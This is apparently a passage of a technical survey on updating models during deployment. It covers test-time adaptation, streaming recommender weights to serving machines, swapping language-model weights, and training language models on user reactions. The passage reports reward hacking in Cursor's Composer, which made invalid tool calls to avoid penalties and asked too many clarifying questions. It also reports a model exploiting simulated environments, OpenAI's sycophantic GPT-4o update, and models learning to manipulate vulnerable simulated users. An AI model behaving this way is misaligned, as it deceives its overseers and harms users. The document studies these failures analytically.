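AdaBN only replaces the stored averages in the normalisation layers with those of the current batch. CMF was the most accurate method on most types of corruption when time was unlimited, but across 240 combinations of corruption and time limit, it was the most accurate in 29 and did worse than no adaptation in 79.

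The harshest setting leaves no spare capacity. When batches arrived a quarter as fast, the ranking of methods was almost the same as with unlimited time. Sreeram and colleagues also count every lost batch as wrong, which fits a camera with one processor. In Alfarra and colleagues' version, the latest adapted model makes predictions for the batches the method skips. This is closer to a service that trains on separate machines, where slow adaptation lowers accuracy but every input still gets a prediction.

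Researchers are developing methods that need less compute. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (2025) presents ELaTTA, which searches for a few coefficients per image without using gradients. The search added 87 milliseconds to a 652-millisecond forward pass.

Stopping adaptation partway can leave a model less accurate than never adapting it. Sreeram and colleagues gave each method one second of extra computing time in total and then froze the model. Five of the six gradient-based methods fell to 0.1% accuracy on the remaining images, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. After about twenty batches, the averages that the frozen model relied on were still poor estimates. The sixth method, a version of SHOT, kept the averages from its original training and stayed at 32.2%. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) accordingly recommends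 reliable feedback and a way to return to earlier weights for systems that update a whole network during use.

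## Putting new weights into service without slowing the answers

A training step doesn't improve live answers until the machines that serve them have the new weights. For a large recommender, sending and loading the weights can take far longer than the step itself, because a step processes a few thousand examples while the model may fill hundreds of terabytes.

### Why publishing takes longer than training

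A 100-gigabit link carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, so sending a 200-terabyte recommender, the size of one Kuaishou has described, takes nearly four and a half hours. Only part of the model changes between updates, but that part grows quickly. Yu and colleagues found that more than 10% of the embedding table in a ByteDance system changed within ten minutes. In *QuickUpdate*, Matam, Ramezani and colleagues (2024) measured 58% over the same interval in one of Meta's models. The table applies these shares to the 200-terabyte model.

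| What the link carries | Size | Time on one 100-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 200 TB | 4 hours 27 minutes |
| 58% of it | 116 TB | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 10% of it | 20 TB | 27 minutes |
| 5% of it | 10 TB | 13 minutes |
| 100,000 embedding vectors | 400 MB | 0.03 seconds |

If 10% of the model changes every ten minutes and takes 27 minutes to send, the link falls behind, just as a trainer does when its compute ratio is above 1. Ten links that each carry a tenth of the table would cut the 27 minutes to under three. But a worldwide service also needs copies of the model in many regions, which multiplies the traffic.

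Loading a new model adds to the delay. Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) describes how, in 2021 and 2022, each serving machine stopped answering while it loaded a complete new model, and spare machines covered for it. If loading takes 20 minutes and the operator can take a tenth of the machines out of service at a time, the rollout needs ten rounds, or three hours and 20 minutes. To finish within an hour, the operator would have to keep a third of the machines spare. Meta's delay in that period was three to six hours.

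### Sending only the rows that changed

ByteDance's Monolith system sends far less data than a full copy of the model, which can be several terabytes and wouldn't fit on the serving machines alongside the old one. The trainer keeps a set of the identifiers whose vectors have changed since the last transfer. Every minute or so it sends those vectors, and the serving machines overwrite the old ones while they continue to answer requests. Each transfer includes a changed vector only once, even if it belongs to a popular video that appeared in 500 mini-batches during that minute.

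Liu and colleagues estimate 400 megabytes a minute, based on 100,000 changed vectors of about 4 kilobytes each (1,024 four-byte numbers). Twenty terabytes every ten minutes is 2 terabytes a minute, 5,000 times as much. The method therefore suits a service whose traffic touches a small part of its table, and helps much less when hundreds of thousands of requests arrive every second.

The dense weights go out once a day, when traffic is lowest. Even if they made up only 0.1% of a five-terabyte model, they would take up 5 gigabytes, more than 12 times the embedding data sent each minute. The serving model therefore combines embedding vectors from the last few minutes with dense weights up to a day old.

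ByteDance's engineers tolerate this mismatch between older dense weights and newer embedding vectors because dense weights change slowly. Every mini-batch contributes to them, and momentum smooths their movement over a very large number of examples. A single video's vector gets few updates, and each can move it a long way. Liu and colleagues saw no obvious loss from the mismatch.

Sending only the new embeddings to the serving machines works well when the dense weights have changed little. Suppose a score is w × e, where w is a dense weight and e is an embedding value. If a day of training moves w from 1.00 to 1.02 and a new video's e from 0.5 to 2.0, the score should rise from 0.50 to 2.04, and sending e alone raises it to 2.00. But if training instead doubles w and halves e, the trainer's score stays at 0.50 while the serving machines, still using the old w, compute 0.25.

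Meta allows a shorter delay for dense weights, tens of minutes in some of its ranking models. Before copying ByteDance's daily schedule, an operator should replay stored traffic through a model with fresh vectors and day-old dense weights, and compare the results with those of a fully fresh model.

Other companies have also stopped sending whole models. *Ekko*, by Sima, Fu and colleagues, describes how Tencent replaced broadcasts that took dozens of minutes with a system built for low-latency updates.

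### Sending only the changes that matter

When 58% of a model changes in ten minutes, sending all the changed rows every ten minutes takes about three and a half times the bandwidth of sending a full copy every hour. Meta's QuickUpdate therefore sends only the 5% of rows that matter most, along with all the dense weights, which make up less than 1% of the model.

The trainer ranks the rows using the running average of squared gradients that its optimiser already keeps for each weight. A row whose average has risen or fallen sharply since the last update probably holds newly learned information. Matam and colleagues compared this with ranking rows by the size of the average itself, which favours rows that were updated heavily long ago. They published a full model, trained for another hour, and then sent 10% of the rows. Ranking by change recovered all of the improvement from a full update,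 while ranking by size recovered 70%.

Rows left out of an update stay out of date, so the serving model gradually drifts from the training copy. The system corrects this with a full update every six hours. On this schedule, the loss stayed within 0.01% of a completely fresh model's, and traffic averaged 43.6% of the model's size per hour. Sending the full model every ten minutes would take 600% an hour, over 13 times as much.

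Over six hours, the partial updates together covered only 7.3% of all rows, because the same busy rows kept ranking highest. Nearly all of the updated rows were among the 10% that mattered most over the whole period. The method works because a recommender's activity is concentrated in few rows, and an operator with more evenly spread activity would need larger updates.

Full updates also leave out rows that have hardly changed in training, which can halve the model's size. Partial updates can't add these rows back. If a user returns after a long absence, that user's row may be missing from the serving model until the next full update, up to six hours later. Matam and colleagues measured an average loss of under 0.001% from these missing rows, but an average over all users is a poor measure of the loss for the few who return.

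The serving machines overwrite weights in place, so a request can read some new rows and some old ones. During a full update, this mixture was better than the old model. With 30% of the weights replaced, it gave about 54% of the full improvement, and with 70% replaced, about 94%.

### Training inside the serving machines

Yu and colleagues' system, LiveUpdate, avoids most of the transfer by training on the machines that serve requests. ByteDance's serving machines run the dense layers on graphics processors (GPUs) and store the embedding tables in ordinary memory. Their CPUs are never more than about 20% busy, and LiveUpdate uses the idle time to train a LoRA module for each embedding table.

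LoRA is suitable because the rows of a table tend to move in similar ways. Yu and colleagues collected the table's gradients, one row of 16 numbers per identifier, and looked for the directions along which they varied most. Between three and six directions, depending on the table, accounted for 80% of the variance. The system can therefore store the changes to the table as a product:

$$\Delta W \approx AB$$

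B holds the k shared directions, and each row of A says how far one identifier's vector has moved along each of them. With k = 3, a changed row needs three numbers instead of 16. To answer a request for identifier i, the machine looks up the original vector and adds row i of A multiplied by B.

The system resets k regularly to the smallest number that satisfies

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{16}^2} \ge 0.8$$

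where $\sigma_j^2$ is the amount of variation along direction j. If the first three directions account for 50%, 20% and 12% of the total, two of them reach only 70%, so k is 3. LiveUpdate also keeps rows of A only for busy identifiers, since the busiest tenth receive 93.8% of all lookups. The modules add about 2% to the memory that the tables use.

Training could easily slow the answers. It reads and writes rows all over memory, which pushes the vectors that requests need out of the processor's cache. When Yu and colleagues ran both workloads together without safeguards, fewer than 10% of lookups found their data in the cache, and P99 more than doubled. LiveUpdate uses three measures to keep the workloads apart:

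1. Server processors divide their cores into groups, each with its own cache. LiveUpdate assigns some groups to requests and the others to training.
2. Before each training cycle, it measures P99. At 10 milliseconds or more, it moves a group of cores from training to requests. At 6 milliseconds or less, it moves one back.
3. The trainer reuses vectors that requests have already fetched, so it reads less from memory.

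In the tests, the full system met a latency limit of 10 milliseconds, and its P99 was almost the same as that of machines that did no training. The abstract gives the result as "P99 latency impact <20ms", which could mean that training adds up to 20 milliseconds to the slowest answers, but the paper's background section gives 20 milliseconds as the service's limit for the whole answer.

The accuracy gain of 0.04 to 0.24% in LiveUpdate's abstract is a gain in AUC over a system that sends every changed row, and the range covers several versions of LiveUpdate. The table shows the average change in AUC, in percent, over an hour with updates every ten minutes.

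| Method | Avazu | Criteo | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | −0.19 | −2.24 | −1.29 |
| QuickUpdate, 5% of rows | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Every changed row | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveUpdate, adjustable k | +0.09 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| LiveUpdate, large fixed k | +0.13 | +0.24 | +0.14 |

Surprisingly, an approximation beats the full set of changes. The gain must come from how or when the module trains, perhaps because the low-rank form filters out noise, but the experiments don't separate these causes. The comparison with QuickUpdate also relies on Yu and colleagues' own version of it.

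LiveUpdate still needs a full update from a separate training cluster every hour because its errors build up. In a two-hour test, its lead began to shrink after 45 minutes. Copying the full 200-terabyte model over one 100-gigabit link would take more than four hours, so the hourly update has to use many links or leave out unchanged rows.

The local trainer also uses only the last ten minutes of requests. In the video feed, which waits 15 minutes before recording a non-tap, the examples would disappear before their labels were ready. When several machines have changed the same row, the system keeps the version from the highest-numbered machine and discards the others' updates.

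### One processor for training and answers

LiveUpdate can use idle processors because recommender systems leave many of them free. Small devices and busy GPUs have less spare capacity, so training has to take some away from requests. Video analytics researchers studied this problem early because city cameras often send video to a small nearby server that must both recognise objects and retrain its models as light and traffic change.

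*Ekya* (Bhardwaj, Xia and colleagues, 2022) weighs accuracy during retraining against accuracy afterwards. Suppose a camera's model is right 60% of the time. Retraining it takes half the GPU for 100 seconds, during which the model has to skip frames and its accuracy falls to 50%. Afterwards its accuracy rises to 80%. Accuracy is therefore 10 points lower for 100 seconds and 20 points higher after that, so retraining raises average accuracy only if the scene stays similar for more than 50 seconds after retraining ends. Ekya runs each retraining job briefly to estimate its benefit, then moves small slices of the GPU from one job to another for as long as the expected accuracy improves.

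*ECCO* (He, Kossmann and colleagues, 2025) runs recognition on the cameras and retraining on the server. Because nearby cameras often see the same changes, it trains one model for each group of similar cameras. In a test with three drones flying in formation, one GPU training a shared model did about as well as three GPUs training separate ones. In larger tests, ECCO supported 3.3 times as many cameras at the same accuracy. *Legilimens* (2025) retrains on the same device that runs recognition, while *DIALER* (2026) argues for avoiding retraining altogether, partly because running it beside live recognition is still difficult.

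In language models, memory is often scarcer than computing time. As a model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results for every word so far in a KV cache to avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new word. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *MOLT* that this cache can grow 3.2-fold within ten seconds, while starting another copy of the model takes up to several minutes. One GPU running a 24-billion-weight model had 20 to 31 gibibytes free, and a LoRA training step on a single 1,024-token example needed 15.8 gibibytes.

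Most of that memory holds results from the step's forward pass that the backward pass will need. When the KV cache has to grow, MOLT deletes some of these results and recomputes them later, which slows the training step but avoids restarting it. With MOLT, requests met their latency target at least 99.7% of the time. With a method that shared only computing time, they met it at most 5% of the time, because the cache ran out of room during bursts. MOLT also completed 1.9 to 3.3 times as much training as a system that abandons the current step whenever requests need memory.

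*DeltaServe* (2026) found a smaller gap. Under heavy load, it met its target for every request by giving requests priority over training, while a rival that kept training when capacity was short met the target for 83%. The two studies used different traffic, so an operator should test with recorded bursts, because a test at average load misses the moments when memory runs out. *Alchemist* (2025) tries to save computation by training on results already produced by serving, but storing them can slow the answers.

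### Replacing a language model's weights

Language models are much smaller than the largest recommenders, but an update can change any of their weights. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up one terabyte, which takes 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sent such a model from 256 training GPUs to 128 serving GPUs in about 1.2 seconds, compared with tens to hundreds of seconds for earlier systems. The transfer was this fast because each GPU had its own 400 gigabits per second of bandwidth. Reassembling weights that the trainer had split across GPUs took 0.52 seconds, and waiting for slower GPUs took 0.36 seconds.

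Sending new weights over the network can take up a small part of the update time. In *FlashNext-RL*, Yao and He (2026) update six copies of a model with 260 gigabytes of weights. The transfer takes about 0.7 seconds, but the whole update takes 15 to 18 seconds, and the copies stop generating text during that time. The pause hardly matters in their system, which generates training examples and takes about 22 minutes per round. Users of a public service would notice it, so the operator would have to update the copies in turn and send requests to the others.

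Some of the extra work comes from converting the weights. *WeightBridge* (2026) explains that training software arranges them for large batches, while serving software arranges them for quick answers, so a byte-for-byte copy won't run.

Updates also need spare memory. When Yao and He let the serving software use 92% of each GPU's memory, the KV cache took up everything available at startup. All six copies then crashed at the first update, because the incoming weights needed 4.83 gibibytes and only 3.3 were free. Lowering the limit to 86% solved the problem but made the cache smaller.

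*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) sends only the weights that have changed, which makes the payload 32 to 54 times smaller with exactly the same result. Rounding probably explains why so few change. Serving software often stores weights in a 16-bit format that spaces values near 0.01 about 0.00006 apart. If a training step moves a weight by 0.000001, the rounded value changes in about one step in 60. The trainer keeps the precise value, so the small moves still add up.

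Swapping weights also affects answers in progress, because the KV cache of a half-written answer was computed with the old weights. The server can handle this in three ways.

| At the swap, the server | Rest of the answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| finishes the answer on the old weights | comes from the old version | needs memory for two models, or delays new requests |
| empties the cache and continues | comes from the new version | processes the whole conversation again |
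| keeps the cache and continues | mixes both versions | no delay, but matches neither version |

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes emptying the cache at every update so that it never mixes versions. This can slow down long conversations. In Licker and colleagues' tests of a 235-billion-weight model, the wait for the first new word was 0.2 seconds with 4,000 tokens of text and 5.7 seconds with 64,000. Many users share each machine, so the delays add up. In Yao and He's system, the cache normally supplied 85% of the text that the model had to read. Emptying it would leave the machines with nearly seven times as much text to process until it filled again.

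Adapters make the choice easier. In MOLT's test model, the adapter and all its training data that must stay in memory took 0.4 gibibytes, compared with 43.9 for the main weights. An adapter of that size would cross a 100-gigabit link in about 0.03 seconds. The server can also hold both adapters at once, using the old one to finish current answers and the new one to start others. A cache built with one adapter can't be reused with another, so a conversation that switches to the new adapter at its next message must be processed again from the beginning.

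An update can also slow a model down if it skips a component that speeds up the model's answers. Yao and He use a small component to guess the next few tokens, which the main model then checks, and each pass produces 2.55 tokens on average. Their trainer doesn't update this component, so its guesses may get worse as the main model changes. That would make answers slower but not wrong.

### Consistent versions or fresh ones

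An operator who wants every answer to come from one complete version needs enough memory for two models, or spare machines. Updating the weights in place gets new information to users sooner, but some answers will use a mixture of old and new weights. After experiments on its recommenders, Meta concluded that for many of them fresh weights matter more than consistent ones. It cut the delay to between 10 and 30 minutes by updating parts of its models in place about every 15 minutes and replacing each model in full about every two hours. It now streams individual pieces of the model as the trainer finishes them, which cuts the delay to about a minute.

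Recommenders can serve a mix of old and new weights because each request reads only a few rows, and a fresh row is usually useful even when the others are old. In a language model, every word passes through all the layers, and each layer has trained on the output of the one before it, so layers from different versions may not work well together. Applying a small update partway through an answer may do little harm, but an operator who can't test that should switch versions between answers. With adapters, keeping both versions loaded takes little memory.

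Yu and colleagues say a recommender's serving machines must all give identical answers, but LiveUpdate lets its machines differ until they next synchronise. A user who refreshes a video feed may then see a different ranking, which is a small annoyance. In an advertising auction, the difference can lead to two different bids for the same view.

In-place updates also make mistakes harder to trace. If weights change every minute, the exact combination that produced a bad answer may never have been saved as a checkpoint. Operators who update in place should therefore log, with every answer, when each part of the model was last updated, so that engineers can at least reconstruct which weights were in use.

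## Updating language models from their users' reactions

Unlike a click predictor, a language model that writes code or prose rarely gets a direct label. Its user may keep an edit, undo it, complain or close the window, and the operator has to turn that behaviour into a numerical reward before the model can learn from it.

### What a reaction tells the trainer

A programmer's reaction to a suggested edit is only indirect evidence of the edit's quality. Programmers may keep an edit without reading it or delete a correct one because their plans changed, and two people can react to the same edit in opposite ways. The reaction also comes late, within an hour for a short coding request and after several hours for a long background task. As in the video feed, the data cover only the suggestions the model showed.

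A reward doesn't tell the trainer which answer would have been right, so trainers use a policy gradient:

$$\nabla J(w) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla \ln \pi_w(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here x is the request, y is an answer, and R(x, y) is its reward. $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights w gives that answer, and J is the average reward. A step along the gradient of J makes well-rewarded answers more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely.

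The formula averages over answers generated with the current weights, which are called on-policy data. To use an older version's answers, the trainer has to multiply each answer's term in the average by the ratio of its probability under the current weights to its probability under the older ones. For long answers this ratio can become very large. If the new weights make each of 500 tokens 1% more likely, the ratio is 1.01 to the power of 500, or about 145, so that one answer counts as much as 145 new ones. Trainers can cap the ratio, which makes the gradient less accurate, or publish weights often enough that the data stay close to on-policy.

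### Cursor's live training

Cursor, the code-editor company, began frequent updates with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and that it releases new versions throughout the day, trained on which suggestions people accept. According to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The aim was to show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance exceeds a threshold. For a threshold of 25%, a suitable reward is +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with acceptance probability p then earns p − 0.25 on average, which is positive only when p is above 25%.

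Cursor reported that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and dismissed fewer.

Cursor then applied the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

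1. The editor records how people respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens.
2. Data pipelines turn these responses into rewards.
3. The trainer calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, and deploys it if there is no significant regression.

Jackson and colleagues keep the data on-policy or nearly so because the reward is already noisy. Older data would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

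Developers train on real users' reactions because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Simulation can also encourage cheating. Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then tries tricks to raise its reward.

Cursor A/B tested the result on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no sample sizes or error bars. If 60% of edits normally survive and the 2.28% is relative, the rate rises to 61.4%, and each version would need about 20,000 edits for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cursor has far more traffic than that, so the gains are probably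 not due to chance.

The test counted much the same reactions that the training rewarded, so it is stronger evidence that training raised the reward than that the code got better. The share of edits that survive can also rise if the model attempts fewer hard edits.

Few other companies have described a comparable loop. Lorica's *What I learned from companies training their own models* (2026) names Thomson Reuters, C3 AI, ByteDance, Cisco and Reddit among those customising models, but it describes further training on a company's own data and gives no sign that weights change in response to live use. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* is a public reconstruction of Cursor's accept-or-reject loop, with an A/B test before each release.

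### Two habits that raised the reward

Training on rewards can produce reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the job better. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

Cursor's pipeline originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call (tool calls are the commands it uses to read files or run programs). Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

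Jackson and colleagues describe this as deliberate, but the policy gradient is enough to produce it. Suppose that on a hard request the model makes a genuine attempt 90% of the time and a broken call 10% of the time, and that one in five genuine attempts succeeds. With a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure, genuine attempts average −0.6, so training makes them less likely. Broken calls get a reward of 0, but they become more common because the two probabilities must add up to 1.

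Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. They score −1 each, worse than genuine attempts, so the same update now favours trying. Cursor's pipeline had discarded examples based on what the model did, which let the model influence its own training data. ByteDance's click pipeline also discards examples, but at random, so the serving software can correct for it.

The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward came from the edits that Composer made, so Composer could lose reward for a bad edit but not for asking a clarifying question. It learned to ask questions when an edit looked risky. If a surviving edit scores +1, an undone edit −1 and a question 0, asking has a higher expected reward whenever the edit has less than a 50% chance of surviving.

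Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward did nothing to discourage questions as edits grew rarer, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply without a correction. Engineers noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function. Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula, but a penalty of 0.4 per question, for example, would move the break-even point from 50% to 30%.

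Tab's training deliberately uses the same incentive, penalizing Tab for a bad suggestion but not for making no suggestion. This works for Tab because a programmer who gets no suggestion can keep typing, whereas someone who asks Composer for a change and gets a question still doesn't have the change.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training has a safeguard against cheating that simulations lack. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark contradicts it. Real users are less forgiving because they have work to finish, so each attempt at cheating is in effect a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

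The argument depends on that condition, which failed in both of their cases. The reward did not reveal the excessive clarifying questions, which engineers found because they were also tracking how often Composer edited code. Users' reactions also miss any fault that people don't notice in time. For example, an edit that works but contains a security hole stays in the codebase and counts as a success.

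OpenAI has documented a case in which pleasing users did not serve their interests. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the reward that had limited flattery.

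This was an ordinary release rather than a five-hour loop, but it bears directly on Cursor's argument because real users did not object in time. A/B tests before the release suggested that users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

An average over all users can also hide harm to a few. Williams, Carroll et al. (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on reactions from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest.

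Cursor's argument is therefore strongest where users soon find out whether an answer was good, for example when code fails to run. It is much weaker for medical, financial or personal advice, where someone can be pleased with a bad answer for months.

### Learning from what users write

If a programmer replies "that breaks the login page" and the system records only a reward of −1, the explanation of what went wrong is lost. Several research systems try to use such explanations through self-distillation, which trains the model, without a hint, to match the outputs of a copy of itself that was given one.

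*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message as the hint. The method compares the model's original answer with how the model would have answered had it known that message, and trains the model towards the latter. Training on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, improved instruction following and other measures of alignment on standard benchmarks without degrading other capabilities.

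Online Experiential Learning, a system from Microsoft Research, draws more general lessons from the feedback. It works in rounds:

1. The deployed model attempts tasks and collects the text that comes back.
2. The same model reads these records one at a time and writes down lessons, such as a rule it has inferred.
3. A frozen copy of the model receives the lessons in its prompt and acts as the teacher. The model in training answers without them, and the trainer adjusts its weights to match the teacher.
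4. The updated model goes back into service and produces new records.

For a request x, lessons e and an answer y that the model in training has written, the loss in step 3 is

$$L = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_w(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid e, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

$y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token t, and |y| is the answer's length. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ, and is zero when they are the same. The model gets a correction at every token instead of a single reward for the whole answer.

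In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the system on two text games whose rules the model had to discover. In Frozen Lake, the player must cross a small grid without falling into a hole. The table shows how often a model with 1.7 billion weights won.

| Source of the lessons | Lessons in the prompt | Lessons trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|
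| None | 7.3% | – |
| A larger model, with 4 billion weights | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| The model's own games | 23.8% | 31.1% |

In the other game, a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban, training a model on written lessons raised its success rate from 7.5% to 21.4%, while training it with the raw records as the hint resulted in a rate of only 7.8%.

The result in the table contrasts with the earlier external-memory experiment, where Mistral Large did better with a stronger model's lessons than with its own. Dong and colleagues suggest that a larger model's lessons may require strategies that the smaller one can't carry out. That would fit both results, since any model that can read a bank's rule can use it equally well, but the same may not be true of a plan for solving a puzzle.

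When trained off-policy, on answers that the teacher had written, the model got steadily worse at following instructions on a separate benchmark. With on-policy training, it stayed close to where it started. Neither game involved real people, and the feedback was always truthful.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for continual learning as a service, updates a live model behind an ordinary chat interface. The system stores each conversation and its reward in a buffer. One GPU trains a LoRA adapter on random batches from the buffer while another answers requests, and the server loads each new adapter when it is ready. Replay is used mainly to train on each recent conversation several times. The trainer deletes each conversation a set number of model updates after it took place.

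In the adversarial test, a model with 8 billion weights had to follow complex rules in its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, while a second model acted as a user and tried to make it break them. The second model adapted as the first improved. The 100 scenarios arrived in five groups of 20, and an automatic checker supplied the rewards.

| Method | Obeyed the rules at the end, all groups | On groups it had not yet met | Loss on earlier groups |
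|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% | – | – |
| Earlier examples in the prompt | 24.1% | 28.3% | 8.9 points |
| PPO, a standard policy-gradient method | 49.0% | 37.6% | 5.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 75.2% | 61.2% | 4.2 points |

The final score of 75.2% includes scenarios the model had trained on, so 61.2% is the better guide to performance on new attacks. With another policy-gradient method, REINFORCE++, raising the age limit for data in the buffer improved results up to 25 updates but made training unstable at 50. Self-distillation still worked at that limit.

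### What the updates do to other abilities

Some organisations cannot easily replace a model at all, because their tests and certificates refer to one exact file. In-Cell Learning changes how such a model behaves without changing the file. A 4-bit model stores each weight as one of 16 levels, multiplied by a scale that it shares with its neighbours. Each level stands for a whole range of values that round to it, called a cell. The method of Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, moves weights only inside their cells:

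$$W = \hat W + M \odot \tanh(s\,BA^{\top})$$

$\hat W$ holds the stored values, and M holds each weight's distance to the nearer edge of its cell. A and B are small trainable matrices, as in LoRA, s is a fixed number, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no weight can leave its cell. Suppose the stored value is 0.10 and the neighbouring levels are 0.07 and 0.14. The cell runs from 0.085 to 0.12, and its nearer edge is 0.015 away, so the weight in use stays between 0.085 and 0.115 and always rounds back to 0.10. The update is a separate file, and deleting it restores the original model exactly.

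This guarantee covers the file, not the model's behaviour. In one run, Liu and colleagues forced an ordinary update back into the cells of a model with 4 billion weights. Every stored value was preserved, but perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 9 to over 3 million. The tanh method never caused such a collapse, but it had side effects. After an update to a model with 8 billion weights, scores on four standard benchmarks moved in different directions.

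| Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-challenge, hard science questions | 54.0 | 61.0 | +7.0 |
| ARC-easy, easier science questions | 78.4 | 82.7 | +4.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 78.0 | 70.9 | −7.1 |
| WinoGrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 71.0 | 68.7 | −2.3 |

Each figure comes from a single run, and Liu and colleagues have no explanation for the gains. HellaSwag scores fell at all five model sizes they tested, though, so that drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The updates taught the models facts from documents and did not use reactions from users.

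A system from November 2026 seems to lose much less. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems*, trained a language model that suggests one item at a time and reads the user's reply before suggesting the next. A second language model played the user. After each session, the recommender wrote one lesson. The system reran the original decision with the lesson in the prompt and kept the lesson only if it helped. Self-distillation then trained the kept lessons into the weights over six rounds.

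Xia and colleagues counted the test sessions in LastFM, a music dataset, that the original model got right but the updated model got wrong.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier successes lost | 3.29% | 3.76% | 3.29% | 4.23% | 3.76% | 4.23% |

The drop on HellaSwag is larger by the same measure. Accuracy fell by a net 7.1 points from 78.0, so the updated model got wrong at least 9% of the questions it had previously got right.

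Much of the gap probably comes from what each study measured. Xia and colleagues tested the recommender on the task it was training for, whereas HellaSwag was unrelated to the facts in the updates. A recommender's music suggestions could stay as good while it got worse at everything else, and these figures would not change. Similarly, Lorica reports that simple LoRA fine-tuning at Thomson Reuters improved the target tasks while other capabilities deteriorated.

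The updates also differed in size. Xia and colleagues trained the recommender for 100 steps per round at a learning rate of one millionth. Liu and colleagues' standard recipe uses a learning rate a thousand times higher and makes 24 passes over the material, because it has to teach the model new facts. Self-distillation requires less change, since the teacher is the same model with a hint and its answers are close to the student's.

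The recommender's figures are also too small to support much, since they correspond to only 7, 8 or 9 lost sessions out of 213. Nearly all of the loss appears in the first round, which could mean that the method is stable or that a few borderline sessions flip whenever the model changes at all. Running the comparison after a round of training on random lessons would help distinguish these explanations.

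Models updated repeatedly from users' reactions also need the usual protections against forgetting. Liu and colleagues wrote six sets of facts into a smaller model one after another. At the end, the model recalled 19.3% of what it had originally learned from the first set, compared with 84.8% when each update also replayed earlier material.

### Feedback loops and manipulation by users

In a live system, a model's current weights shape the data it is later trained on, which can help. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights was first trained on existing logs. It then answered new tasks, and simulated users reacted to its answers. A second round of training on those reactions improved every method in the comparison.

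The same loop can also amplify a slight bias in users' reactions. Suppose users approve of flattering answers 52% of the time and plain ones 50% of the time, and each update multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 1.02 as a result. If the two kinds of answer start out equally likely, flattering ones become 100 times as likely as plain ones after about 233 updates. At one update every five hours, that takes about seven weeks, and each update is too small to look alarming on its own.

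Loops that use a reward model, a smaller network that predicts the score an expert would give, have a related problem. As training changes the main model's answers, they become less like the ones the reward model was trained on. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) handles this by pausing every few hundred steps to collect an expert model's grades on new answers and fine-tune the reward model on those grades.

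Users may also try to steer a model on purpose. In March 2016, Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after users provoked it into posting racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the worst messages came from a feature that repeated users' words, so it is unclear how much the model itself had learned.

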